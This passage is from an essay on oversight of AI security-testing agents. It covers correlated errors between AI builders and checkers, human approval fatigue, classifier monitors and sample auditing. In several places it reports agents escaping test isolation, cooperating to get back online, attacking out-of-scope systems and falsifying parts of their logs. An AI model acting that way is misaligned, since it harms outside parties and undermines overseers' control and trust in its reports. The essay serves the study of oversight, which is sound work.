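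The Hugging Face case is the main difficulty for this view. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they got out through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, and the agents got out again within days. Isolation depends on software, and these agents were being tested on their ability to break software, so a barrier that contained an older model may not contain a newer one.

Configuration mistakes also keep happening, even at organisations they have recently hurt. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations. In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Mathur,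 in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that it ran the tests with the internet off. This is a good argument for having more than one barrier, so that a mistake in one doesn't expose outsiders.

Full isolation isn't possible for every test, either. The retailer can seal off a copy of its shop, but an agent that tests the live shop needs a connection to it, and the live shop is connected to the payment processor. A filter outside the agent's control could block connections to all addresses except those on an approved list. That would help a lot, but somebody has to write the list correctly, and the filter wouldn't block an action that deletes customers' accounts at an approved address.

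There is a strong case for only some kinds of human oversight. Having a person approve every action would have been unworkable at OpenAI, where the agents sent 70,000 messages in about five days, or roughly ten a minute, on top of everything else they did. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the records afterwards. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI says that none of the attempts at falsification it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Any logs a supervisor relies on still need to come from a source the agent can't alter.

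Automated systems can do much of the monitoring. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. But a single agent was responsible for the main chain of attacks on Hugging Face, so even if 700 attacking agents were reduced to seven, those seven might still be enough to carry out a similar attack.

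The open-source maintainer who refused the malicious code should also not be counted as part of AISI's supervision. The maintainer did what a good human reviewer should do, but never agreed to be part of the test, and AISI could not know that the next maintainer would be as careful. If the retailer's agent is harmless only because strangers keep catching it, the retailer is shifting the work of oversight onto other people.

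The incidents best support having a supervisor who can stop a run, helped by automatic monitoring and limits that the agent can't change. Stopping a run may not always need a person, as OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. Restarting is harder to automate safely. When the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI's responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents had been cooperating. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Before restarting, somebody needed to ask what the agents had been trying to do, as well as how they had got out.

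## Why one AI checking another can miss the same errors

A second AI model can review an agent's work faster and more cheaply than a person can, as OpenAI's experiments with screening risky actions suggest. But the review only helps if it catches the mistakes the first model makes. Suppose an AI writes the page where a retailer's customers download their invoices. The page checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them. A second AI reviews the code, finds the login check and approves it. A third tries to attack the page without logging in, is blocked and moves on. Neither notices that any logged-in customer can read other customers' invoices by changing a number in the web address.

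Ghanem expects gaps like this when related models do all three jobs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Security work has several stages because a later stage can catch what an earlier one missed.
2. A later stage can do this only if it makes different mistakes.
3. AI models that learned from much the same data tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Therefore a company that uses related models at every stage has less protection than the number of stages suggests.

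The third premise is the one that needs evidence. Ghanem expects it to hold because a model tends to write the kind of code that was common in its training data, and the same familiarity makes the model less likely to flag that code as suspicious.

He also thinks existing standards can overlook the problem. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, counts a checker as independent if its organisation is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions while using the same AI model.

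### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Let *b(x)* be the chance that the builder makes a flaw when handling case *x*, and *t(x)* the chance that the checker misses that flaw. Write E[*b*] and E[*t*] for the averages over all the cases the company handles. If the builder's errors and the checker's had nothing to do with each other, a flaw would get past both in E[*b*] × E[*t*] of cases. In general,

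*escape rate = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t).*

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the checker tends to do badly on the same cases as the builder, and negative if it tends to do well where the builder does badly.

This idea goes back to *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). In their model, two teams' errors have a positive covariance even when the teams never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. In flight-control software, for example, landing in turbulent wind is harder to handle than level flight in calm air. If one team gets a case wrong, the case is probably hard, so the other team is more likely to get it wrong too. Ghanem claims that related AI models add to an overlap that would exist anyway.

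He measures the overlap with the coincident-failure ratio, ρ, which is the true escape rate divided by E[*b*] × E[*t*]. If ρ is 1, the checker misses the builder's flaws no more often than anyone else's. If ρ is 4, it misses them four times as often.

Suppose the retailer's AI writes 10,000 pieces of code. In the 9,000 ordinary pieces, it makes a flaw 2% of the time and an AI checker misses 5% of flaws. In the 1,000 harder pieces, which perhaps control who can see what, it makes a flaw 40% of the time and the checker misses 60% of flaws. The AI therefore makes 180 flaws in the ordinary code and 400 in the hard code. The checker's miss rate averages 10.5% over all the code, so if the two AIs' errors were independent, the checker would miss about 61 flaws (0.6% of all pieces). It actually misses 9 in the ordinary code and 240 in the hard code, for a total of 249 (2.5%), which is about 4.1 times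 as many (ρ ≈ 4.1).

Other checkers would do very differently with the same 580 flaws:

| Checker | Misses in ordinary code | Misses in hard code | Average miss rate | Flaws that escape | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related AI | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 249 | 4.1 |
| Even checker | 10% | 10% | 10% | 58 | 1 |
| Poor but even checker | 40% | 40% | 40% | 232 | 1 |
| Specialist in hard code | 11% | 1% | 10% | 24 | 0.4 |

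The related AI and the even checker have almost the same average miss rate, but the related AI lets through more than four times as many of this builder's flaws. The poor checker's average miss rate is almost four times the related AI's, yet it lets through slightly fewer of those flaws. A vendor's published miss rate is therefore not much use to the retailer unless the vendor measured it on flaws like the ones this builder makes.

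The retailer's goal is few escapes, though, not a low ρ. The poor checker has a perfect ρ of 1 but misses 232 flaws. ρ helps explain why a checker with a good average can do worse than expected.

Adding more related checkers helps less than it would if their misses were independent. If a third AI with the same weaknesses attacks the finished code, 144 flaws still escape, compared with about 6 under independence. If the retailer uses the even checker for that stage instead, 25 escape. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved the general result in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Repeating one method of finding faults is less effective than independence predicts whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others. Combining methods with opposite strengths can do better than independence predicts, as with the specialist in the table.

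These figures are averages over the retailer's ordinary work, but attackers don't search at random. An attacker who knows which code AI models find hard will look there first, and 24% of those pieces contain a flaw that the related AI missed. Ghanem adds that an attacker could create such a weak spot by planting bad examples in public code that many models learn from. The AIs that build, defend and try to break the software might then all learn the same error.

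### Twenty-seven students and 48 programs by AI agents

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of the same program and the system uses the answer most versions give. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

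*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project with one another, but the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been the most difficult.

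*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote programs from the original specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

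Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. These 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of the pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agents.

The ratio of 429 to 115 probably understates the overlap. One poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected if the programs failed independently. Without it, about 30 would be expected, yet the remaining programs would still fail together on at least 419 inputs.

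Most of the shared failures involved testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and Ghanem relies on this when he argues that people must keep authority over what software should do. The circle error, however, looks like an ordinary geometry mistake, and any checker that knew the geometry could have caught it. Two other conditions, about angles, were ambiguous and led some programs to a different answer. A better checker can't settle this kind of ambiguity, because somebody has to decide which reading is right.

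Ron and colleagues also had every trio of programs vote on each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio, which they take as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. We would expect this if two programs in a trio share a mistake, because they outvote the one that got it right. A checker that writes its own version of a program and compares the answers will also miss mistakes that both versions share.

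### Twelve models and 224 problems

The launch program is a single, rather old task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems, in five languages. It left out problems too easy or too hard to be informative, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

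On typical inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, the share rose to 72%. Security flaws often involve unusual inputs, so the 72% figure may be more relevant to the retailer.

Having five programs from different models vote raised average reliability (the chance of passing every test for a problem) from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

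When Nogueira and colleagues asked models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution, the models' programs still failed on much the same tests as before. The study looked at how models write code, not how they review it, but the result is a reason to doubt that a company can create an independent checker by telling the model that wrote its code to act as a hostile reviewer.

Failures that look different can also have the same cause. On one grid-layout problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. The researchers read the code and found that most of the programs made the same mistake of using general facts, such as the grid's size, and ignoring where things were on it. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore make them look more independent than they are.

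However, part of the measured overlap would probably appear between unrelated human programmers too, because some tests are harder than others. The comparison with chance doesn't account for this, since it treats every test within a category as equally hard. A shared failure does the same damage to the retailer whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Replacing one model may help if the two share a flaw, but if the task is hard for every model, the retailer needs a checker that is good at that task.

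### Do better models share more errors?

Both experiments compared builders with other builders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how one model checks another, because it also used models as judges. Nine models marked other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

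Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent of the models they check just as people come to rely on them more.

Nogueira and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models. The two results may be compatible. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while a strong model in Nogueira's coding study could look unusual simply because it avoided the simple errors that weak models share. Answering an exam question is also very different from writing a program. We can learn little from either result about two of today's best models checking each other, because Goel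 and colleagues published in early 2025, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly due to their cost.

ρ can also rise while fewer flaws escape. Suppose better models cut the builder's error rate in the example to 0.5% on ordinary code and 10% on hard code, and the checker's miss rates to 1% and 30%. Then ρ rises from 4.1 to 5.4, but only about 30 flaws escape instead of 249. Supporters of full autonomy can fairly call this a huge improvement. But nearly all 30 flaws are in the hard code, where the retailer's other AI checkers are probably weakest as well.

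### Where else could independence come from?

Ghanem expects human reviewers to make different mistakes from the AI builder, because people learn in other ways and from other material. One objection is that people share errors too, as Knight and Leveson found. Ghanem replies that two human reviewers may well make the same mistakes as each other, but a reviewer is useful here if their mistakes differ from the AI builder's.

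Ghanem's expectation that people would miss different errors than an AI is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. He cites research in which altered inputs that fool AI classifiers had much less effect on people, but that task is very different from reviewing a shop's code. The launch program offers some evidence against him, because according to Ron and colleagues, the faults that the students shared in the 1980s also came mainly from the geometry. If people and AI agents make mistakes at the same places in a specification, ρ for a human reviewer could be above 1 too. It also depends on how the company organises the review, because someone who has already seen the AI's verdict may adopt its mistakes.

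**From another vendor's model, in part.** Ghanem lists six things that a builder and a checker can have in common:

- their training data
- the base model from which developers made them
- the training method and the vendor
- the tools and prompts around them
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against, such as a written specification or the model's own expectations

Changing vendors deals with the third and some of the second, but two vendors' models may still have learned from the same public code. Ghanem therefore predicts that a vendor's name will be a poor guide to ρ, though nobody has tested this properly.

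In the coding study, the best pair of models achieved 69% of the possible improvement when five of their programs voted, while one pair of weak models did worse by voting. No combination beat the best model working alone. This result is less discouraging for checking than for voting, because weak programs can outvote a strong one, whereas a checker that only raises objections can't overrule a correct program. It can still waste the engineers' time with false alarms.

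Ghanem probably goes too far in giving related checkers no credit when a company decides how much autonomy to allow. The related AI in the example missed 249 flaws but caught the other 331, so it is still useful if the retailer doesn't mistake it for an independent check.

Tools that aren't AI can provide a separate check for the flaws they cover. A static analyser searches code for known kinds of mistake, and a sanitiser monitors a running program for misuse of memory. Like fuzzers, these tools don't share the AI builder's training, and Ghanem prefers them to AI checkers wherever they exist.

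Sanitisers and fuzzers catch only some kinds of flaw. Suppose 100 of the 249 escaped flaws are memory errors and a sanitiser catches 95 of them. The other 154 still escape, and many of those will be mistakes about who is allowed to do what. A fuzzer wouldn't catch the retailer's invoice flaw, because the page doesn't crash when it shows a customer somebody else's invoice.

Mathematical proof offers stronger assurance. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code does what its specification requires. The proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. It also can't show that the specification requires the right behavior.

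Testing software can lose its independence if an AI decides what it should check. If the model that wrote the invoice page also writes its tests, it may test that visitors have to log in but not whether they can open other people's invoices. The software will then run those tests correctly but miss any flaw in who can open an invoice.

### Measuring ρ

Nobody has measured ρ across building, defending and attacking. Ghanem acknowledges this and presents the claim that related models fail together in all three jobs as a hypothesis. The coding studies, which measured overlap between builders, and the exam study, which measured favouritism among judges, make the hypothesis more plausible. But none of them tracked a security flaw written by one model through review by a second and attack by a third.

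A company could measure ρ for one builder and one checker by collecting flaws the builder made, planting flaws from elsewhere, and comparing how often the checker missed those from each source. Ghanem recommends doing this separately for each type of flaw, since a checker might be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on permissions.

The planted flaws have to be about as hard, on average, as the company's normal range of work. If they are too easy, the checker will miss few of them and ρ will look too high. Both sets of flaws also need to be fairly large. If the checker missed 43 of 100 flaws made by the builder and 21 of 200 planted ones, the estimate of ρ would be 4.1, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 to 6.5. At the error rates in the example, the builder would have to write about 1,700 pieces of code to produce those 100 flaws.

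Measuring ρ also requires somebody to know where the flaws are. Ron and colleagues had a trusted reference program that gave the right answers, but the retailer has nothing like that for its shop. The test will leave out flaws that every available check misses, so the measured ρ will tend to be too low.

A high ρ wouldn't prove that shared training caused the shared errors, because Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts a ρ above 1 even for unrelated checkers, as long as the same cases are hard for both. Ghanem would count his hypothesis as refuted if related models had a ρ of about 1, but comparing a related and an unrelated checker on the same flaws would be more informative. His proposed experiment would also make that comparison.

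### When the independent check has to be a person

Shared errors are a reason to have independent checks, and a person is only one way to provide them. For the invoice page, a short script could log in as one customer and try to open another's invoice. It would catch the flaw every time and cost almost nothing to run, and the retailer could run it after every change. Having an engineer read the code instead would be slower and probably less reliable.

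A person becomes more useful where no such tool exists and nobody has shown that another AI makes different mistakes. This may be true of much of the hard code in the example. This reason for human review may not be permanent, because a new tool or a well-measured AI checker could remove it for one type of flaw at a time.

The script also works only because somebody has decided that customers may see their own invoices and nobody else's. Suppose a business customer has several branches, and its head office asks to see all their invoices. One AI might allow this, another might forbid it, and a third could side with either. Their votes wouldn't settle what the retailer had promised its customers, so someone with authority over the specification has to decide.

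## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A person at the retailer has to decide whose invoices a customer may see, but it is less clear that a person should also check every step an AI agent takes. Suppose an engineer approves the agent's commands one at a time, and after 200 harmless commands, the next one would delete the customer accounts. Her approval protects the retailer only if she notices the difference, and research going back to the 1980s suggests that people in her position often miss such problems.

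### Bias, complacency, fatigue and lost skill

With automation bias, the engineer accepts the AI's suggestion even though the evidence in front of her shows it is wrong. With complacency, she stops looking at the evidence because the system has nearly always been right. Approval fatigue has much the same effect, but it comes from the number of requests. Loss of skill is slower, but after two years of letting the agent test the shop, she may be unable to tell a good attack plan from a bad one even when she is paying full attention.

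Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more reliable a machine is, the less often its operator has to take over, so she has had less practice when she must. Ghanem cites both this paper and a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Training and instructions did little to prevent either, though people were more vigilant when the machine's reliability varied.

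In the best-known study of AI coding assistants, Perry and colleagues (2023) found that participants who had an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The finding is dated because the assistant was much weaker than today's agents. The experiment also compared people who had AI help with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether a person improves an AI's work. That would require measuring how secure the AI's code was without the person.

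### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them, so these rates don't show that anyone was careless.

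The same problem affects an observation in *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025), which describes a penetration-testing agent that by default asks its user to approve each shell command. In tests on three practice machines in June 2024, the user "very rarely" refused, and Henke suggests that the approval step might eventually be removed. But he gives no count, and the user was supposed to refuse only commands that might hit the wrong system or knock the target offline. Refusals may have been rare because the agent proposed few such commands or because the user missed some, and we can't tell which from the refusal rate.

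To find out, somebody has to plant bad commands and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's totals imply these results:

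| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

People also did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, which is where the retailer would most need them. They blocked only 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it caught. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share blocked from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. This is some evidence against the hope that people will catch what an AI checker misses.

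Anthropic wants customers to use auto mode, so we should look for ways the test favoured it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something. Anthropic doesn't say how often they blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. The dangerous commands were also obvious. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

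Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

A 13.6% catch rate can still be worth having. If one action in a thousand would do $100,000 of damage, requiring human approval with that catch rate prevents an average of $13.60 of damage per action. A ten-second review by an engineer who earns $100 an hour costs 28 cents. With the classifier already in place, though, the review prevents only about 57 cents of damage. Requests about harmless actions may also wear down her attention, making her less likely to stop a dangerous one later.

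All of this comes from ordinary programming, where a command that copies passwords stands out. In a penetration test, copying passwords may be the agent's job, and the only sign of trouble may be one wrong digit in the target's address. People are probably worse at spotting a wrong digit than an out-of-place command. An address filter would catch the wrong digit better than a person would, and Henke suggests one as a possible condition for removing the human.

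### Dangerous commands and bad plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. They may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but they are clearly not approving plans by reflex.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but people also know what they asked for and can recognise when an agent is doing something else, whereas they may have no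 idea what a particular command will do.

Permission requests often don't show reviewers what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes most approval requests in commercial products as a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that paper examined. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information.

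Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests this way, but this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. All these figures are self-reports from volunteers.

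Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed, were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action. That is only a correlation, but it makes sense that people review better when they have something concrete to examine. The experts who rejected more than a third of Claude Code's patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws had the same advantage. They were also reading complete patches to look for mistakes, and mistakes were common, whereas an engineer who approves commands might see one real danger in a thousand.

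### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary.

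The result depended on which partner was better. When people were, adding AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments they cite, an AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks:

- At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. The retailer would do better to use the AI alone.
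- At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that whichever of the human and the AI performs better may also be better at picking whose answer to trust in each case. If so, as agents improve, human checks that now help could start to make results worse, which supports those who expect full autonomy.

But in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's suggestion, so people could replace right answers with wrong ones. An engineer who can only refuse actions has fewer ways to do harm. She can delay the test by refusing a harmless action, but she can't choose a worse attack. Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. A supervisor who stops ten harmless runs and one that would have deleted the customer database is wrong ten times out of eleven, but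 the retailer would probably consider the delays worthwhile.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the three researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. It used AI agents to find papers and extract the results, giving 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so most of this research doesn't show whether the person was needed. The agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

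Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This association doesn't prove cause, but it suggests that the retailer's engineer should set the scope and judge how much each finding matters while the agent runs the attacks. She would contribute less by remaking decisions the agent has already made.

### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's point to AI agents. Their argument goes roughly like this:

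1. A good overseer needs attention, an accurate picture of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work.
2. Long use of AI agents erodes all three.
3. Therefore people become worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it, or as the paper puts it, "oversight degrades the overseer".

The second premise is plausible. The evidence includes research on older kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of boredom, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of it comes from other kinds of work, so it is only suggestive for security testing.

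The slogan also combines two separate causes. Approving hundreds of requests may tire the engineer, but she loses her skill because the agent does the testing. If she stopped overseeing it, she would practise even less. This is a reason to change how people oversee agents, as Mitchell and colleagues want, but only a weak reason to end oversight.

They also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not observed one. Developers may train agents on whether users approve of the agents' work. A tired user approves whatever is confident and easy to skim, so training could produce agents that write more confident, skimmable summaries, which would make careful review harder still.

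Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users judge a page, while agent users have to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan, and that agents change too quickly for people to adjust. This rapid change also weakens their case, since a study of last year's tools may not describe next year's.

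Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that explanations can be wrong, that people may accept them without thinking, and that neither explanations nor logs help someone who is exhausted. I expect the retailer would need both better information and fewer requests.

The last objection to permanent oversight is that agents will become trustworthy enough not to need it. The best reply is that nobody has demonstrated this yet. Another reply is that current regulations require oversight, but this doesn't show that the regulations are right.

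A harder objection is that a machine could approve the agent's commands, which would require neither a perfect agent nor an alert human. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks as a supplement to human review, but if a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and isn't subject to fatigue, they need to explain what a person adds at that checkpoint.

### Checking a sample carefully

Ghanem proposes that people check fewer actions and check them properly. He hypothesizes that, when an agent takes many actions within preset limits, auditing a sample afterwards will catch more bad actions than approving each one beforehand. He hasn't tested this, but he argues that Parasuraman and Manzey's findings predict it.

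Let *a* be the share of bad actions that approvers catch, *q* the share that auditors catch among the actions they examine, and *s* the share of actions they examine. If the sample is random, the audit catches more when

*s × q > a*.

If inattentive approvers catch 20% of bad actions and auditors catch 90% of those they review, the audit has to cover more than 22% of actions (0.2 ÷ 0.9) to catch more than the approvers do. A 5% audit would catch only 4.5% of the bad actions. If approvers catch only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the audit needs to cover 6%.

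Ghanem would count his hypothesis as refuted if approvers kept up their catch rate as the number of actions rose. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell, but this supports only half of his hypothesis because the study had no auditors, and the 90% figure is a guess.

What reviewers catch also depends on how long they spend on each action. Approving 1,000 actions at ten seconds each takes about 2.8 hours. In the same time, an auditor could spend 45 seconds on each of 222 actions, but that probably isn't enough to catch 90% of the bad ones. At three minutes each, the audit would take about 11 hours.

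A small audit can be enough if the agent keeps making the same mistake. If the agent makes it 20 times, and auditors examine a random 5% of actions and recognize 90% of the mistakes they examine, the chance that they catch it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.9)²⁰, or about 60%. They can then search the records for the other cases and fix the cause. People who approve each action before it runs would also have 20 chances to notice the mistake, but someone who doesn't understand the command may approve it every time, and someone who refuses it once may not ask why it appeared.

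Choosing the sample well helps even more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, and a filter picks out 100 suspicious actions that include 8 of the bad ones. Auditors who examine those 100 would catch about 7 of the 10, compared with 2 for the approvers. They should also examine a random sample of the other 900 to learn what the filter misses.

An audit requires a record, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do.

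Auditing afterwards is also too late for irreversible actions. If the agent sends card numbers to a stranger, a perfect audit the next morning will discover the leak but not prevent it. An approver who catches only 20% of such actions still prevents some of them. Ghanem accounts for this by limiting his hypothesis to reversible actions. The retailer could use the time it saves on those to review irreversible actions more carefully. If only 20 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, an engineer who approves just those can spend eight minutes on each without working longer than before.

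### Keeping a reviewer alert

One remedy, which Ghanem already requires at L2, is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. He cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI, though Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike it. The method works better for reviewing findings than for approving commands. The retailer's engineer can read the recorded steps of an attack and rate its severity before she sees the agent's rating, but a permission request already shows her what the agent recommends.

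Planted faults show whether a reviewer is still checking. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the reviewer overrules the machine with how often it is wrong, but this comparison is of little use when mistakes are rare. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer who sees 500 actions will have nothing to refuse about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If the retailer plants 20 bad requests that can't actually run and she catches 17, it can estimate her catch rate at 85%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Planted requests may also keep her alert by giving her something to find.

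The retailer should also count the harmless requests the reviewer refuses, because otherwise she could pass the test by refusing everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff rather than to improve the review. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted request should get a break, a change of task or retraining.

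The remedy for lost skill is practice without the AI. Once a month, the engineer could test part of the shop by hand, with known flaws planted in it so the retailer can see whether she is getting worse. This takes time the agent was supposed to save, so Ghanem wants companies to schedule it rather than assume it will happen.

### Fewer approvals, or no people?

The evidence against routine approval is fairly strong, but it concerns only one narrow part of oversight, an operator answering a stream of requests. Even auto mode keeps people involved. It returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's staff also wrote the default blocking rules, and users can change many of them.

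Supervisors may be no better than operators. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June 2026 and wrongly let the tests continue, while AISI's staff stopped its tests within an hour. We can't tell from Anthropic's experiment which is more typical, because its testers only approved or refused single commands. The experiment also doesn't affect the reasons for oversight that are unrelated to catching mistakes, such as the need for the payment processor's consent.

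Poor human review also doesn't make the agent safer. If approvers catch 14% of dangerous actions, the retailer has been relying on a weak safeguard, and dropping it makes sense once something better is in place. For a coding agent, the replacement might be a classifier like Anthropic's. For an agent whose job is to attack systems, the retailer would first need to test whether the classifier can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

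## Who authorises a test, who answers for it and who can stop it

No perfect AI tester exists, but imagining one helps to sort the reasons for oversight. If the retailer bought one, it would find every flaw in the shop, report nothing false, stay within its scope and never crash the checkout. If people would still have work to do alongside it, better AI can't make that work unnecessary.

Ghanem reserves three jobs for people: deciding what the software is for, answering for what happens, and holding a last-resort power to halt. He accepts that his argument depends partly on the current state of machine reasoning, which could change. Imagining a flawless AI tester therefore puts his argument to a harder test than he does.

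### Deciding what the shop is for

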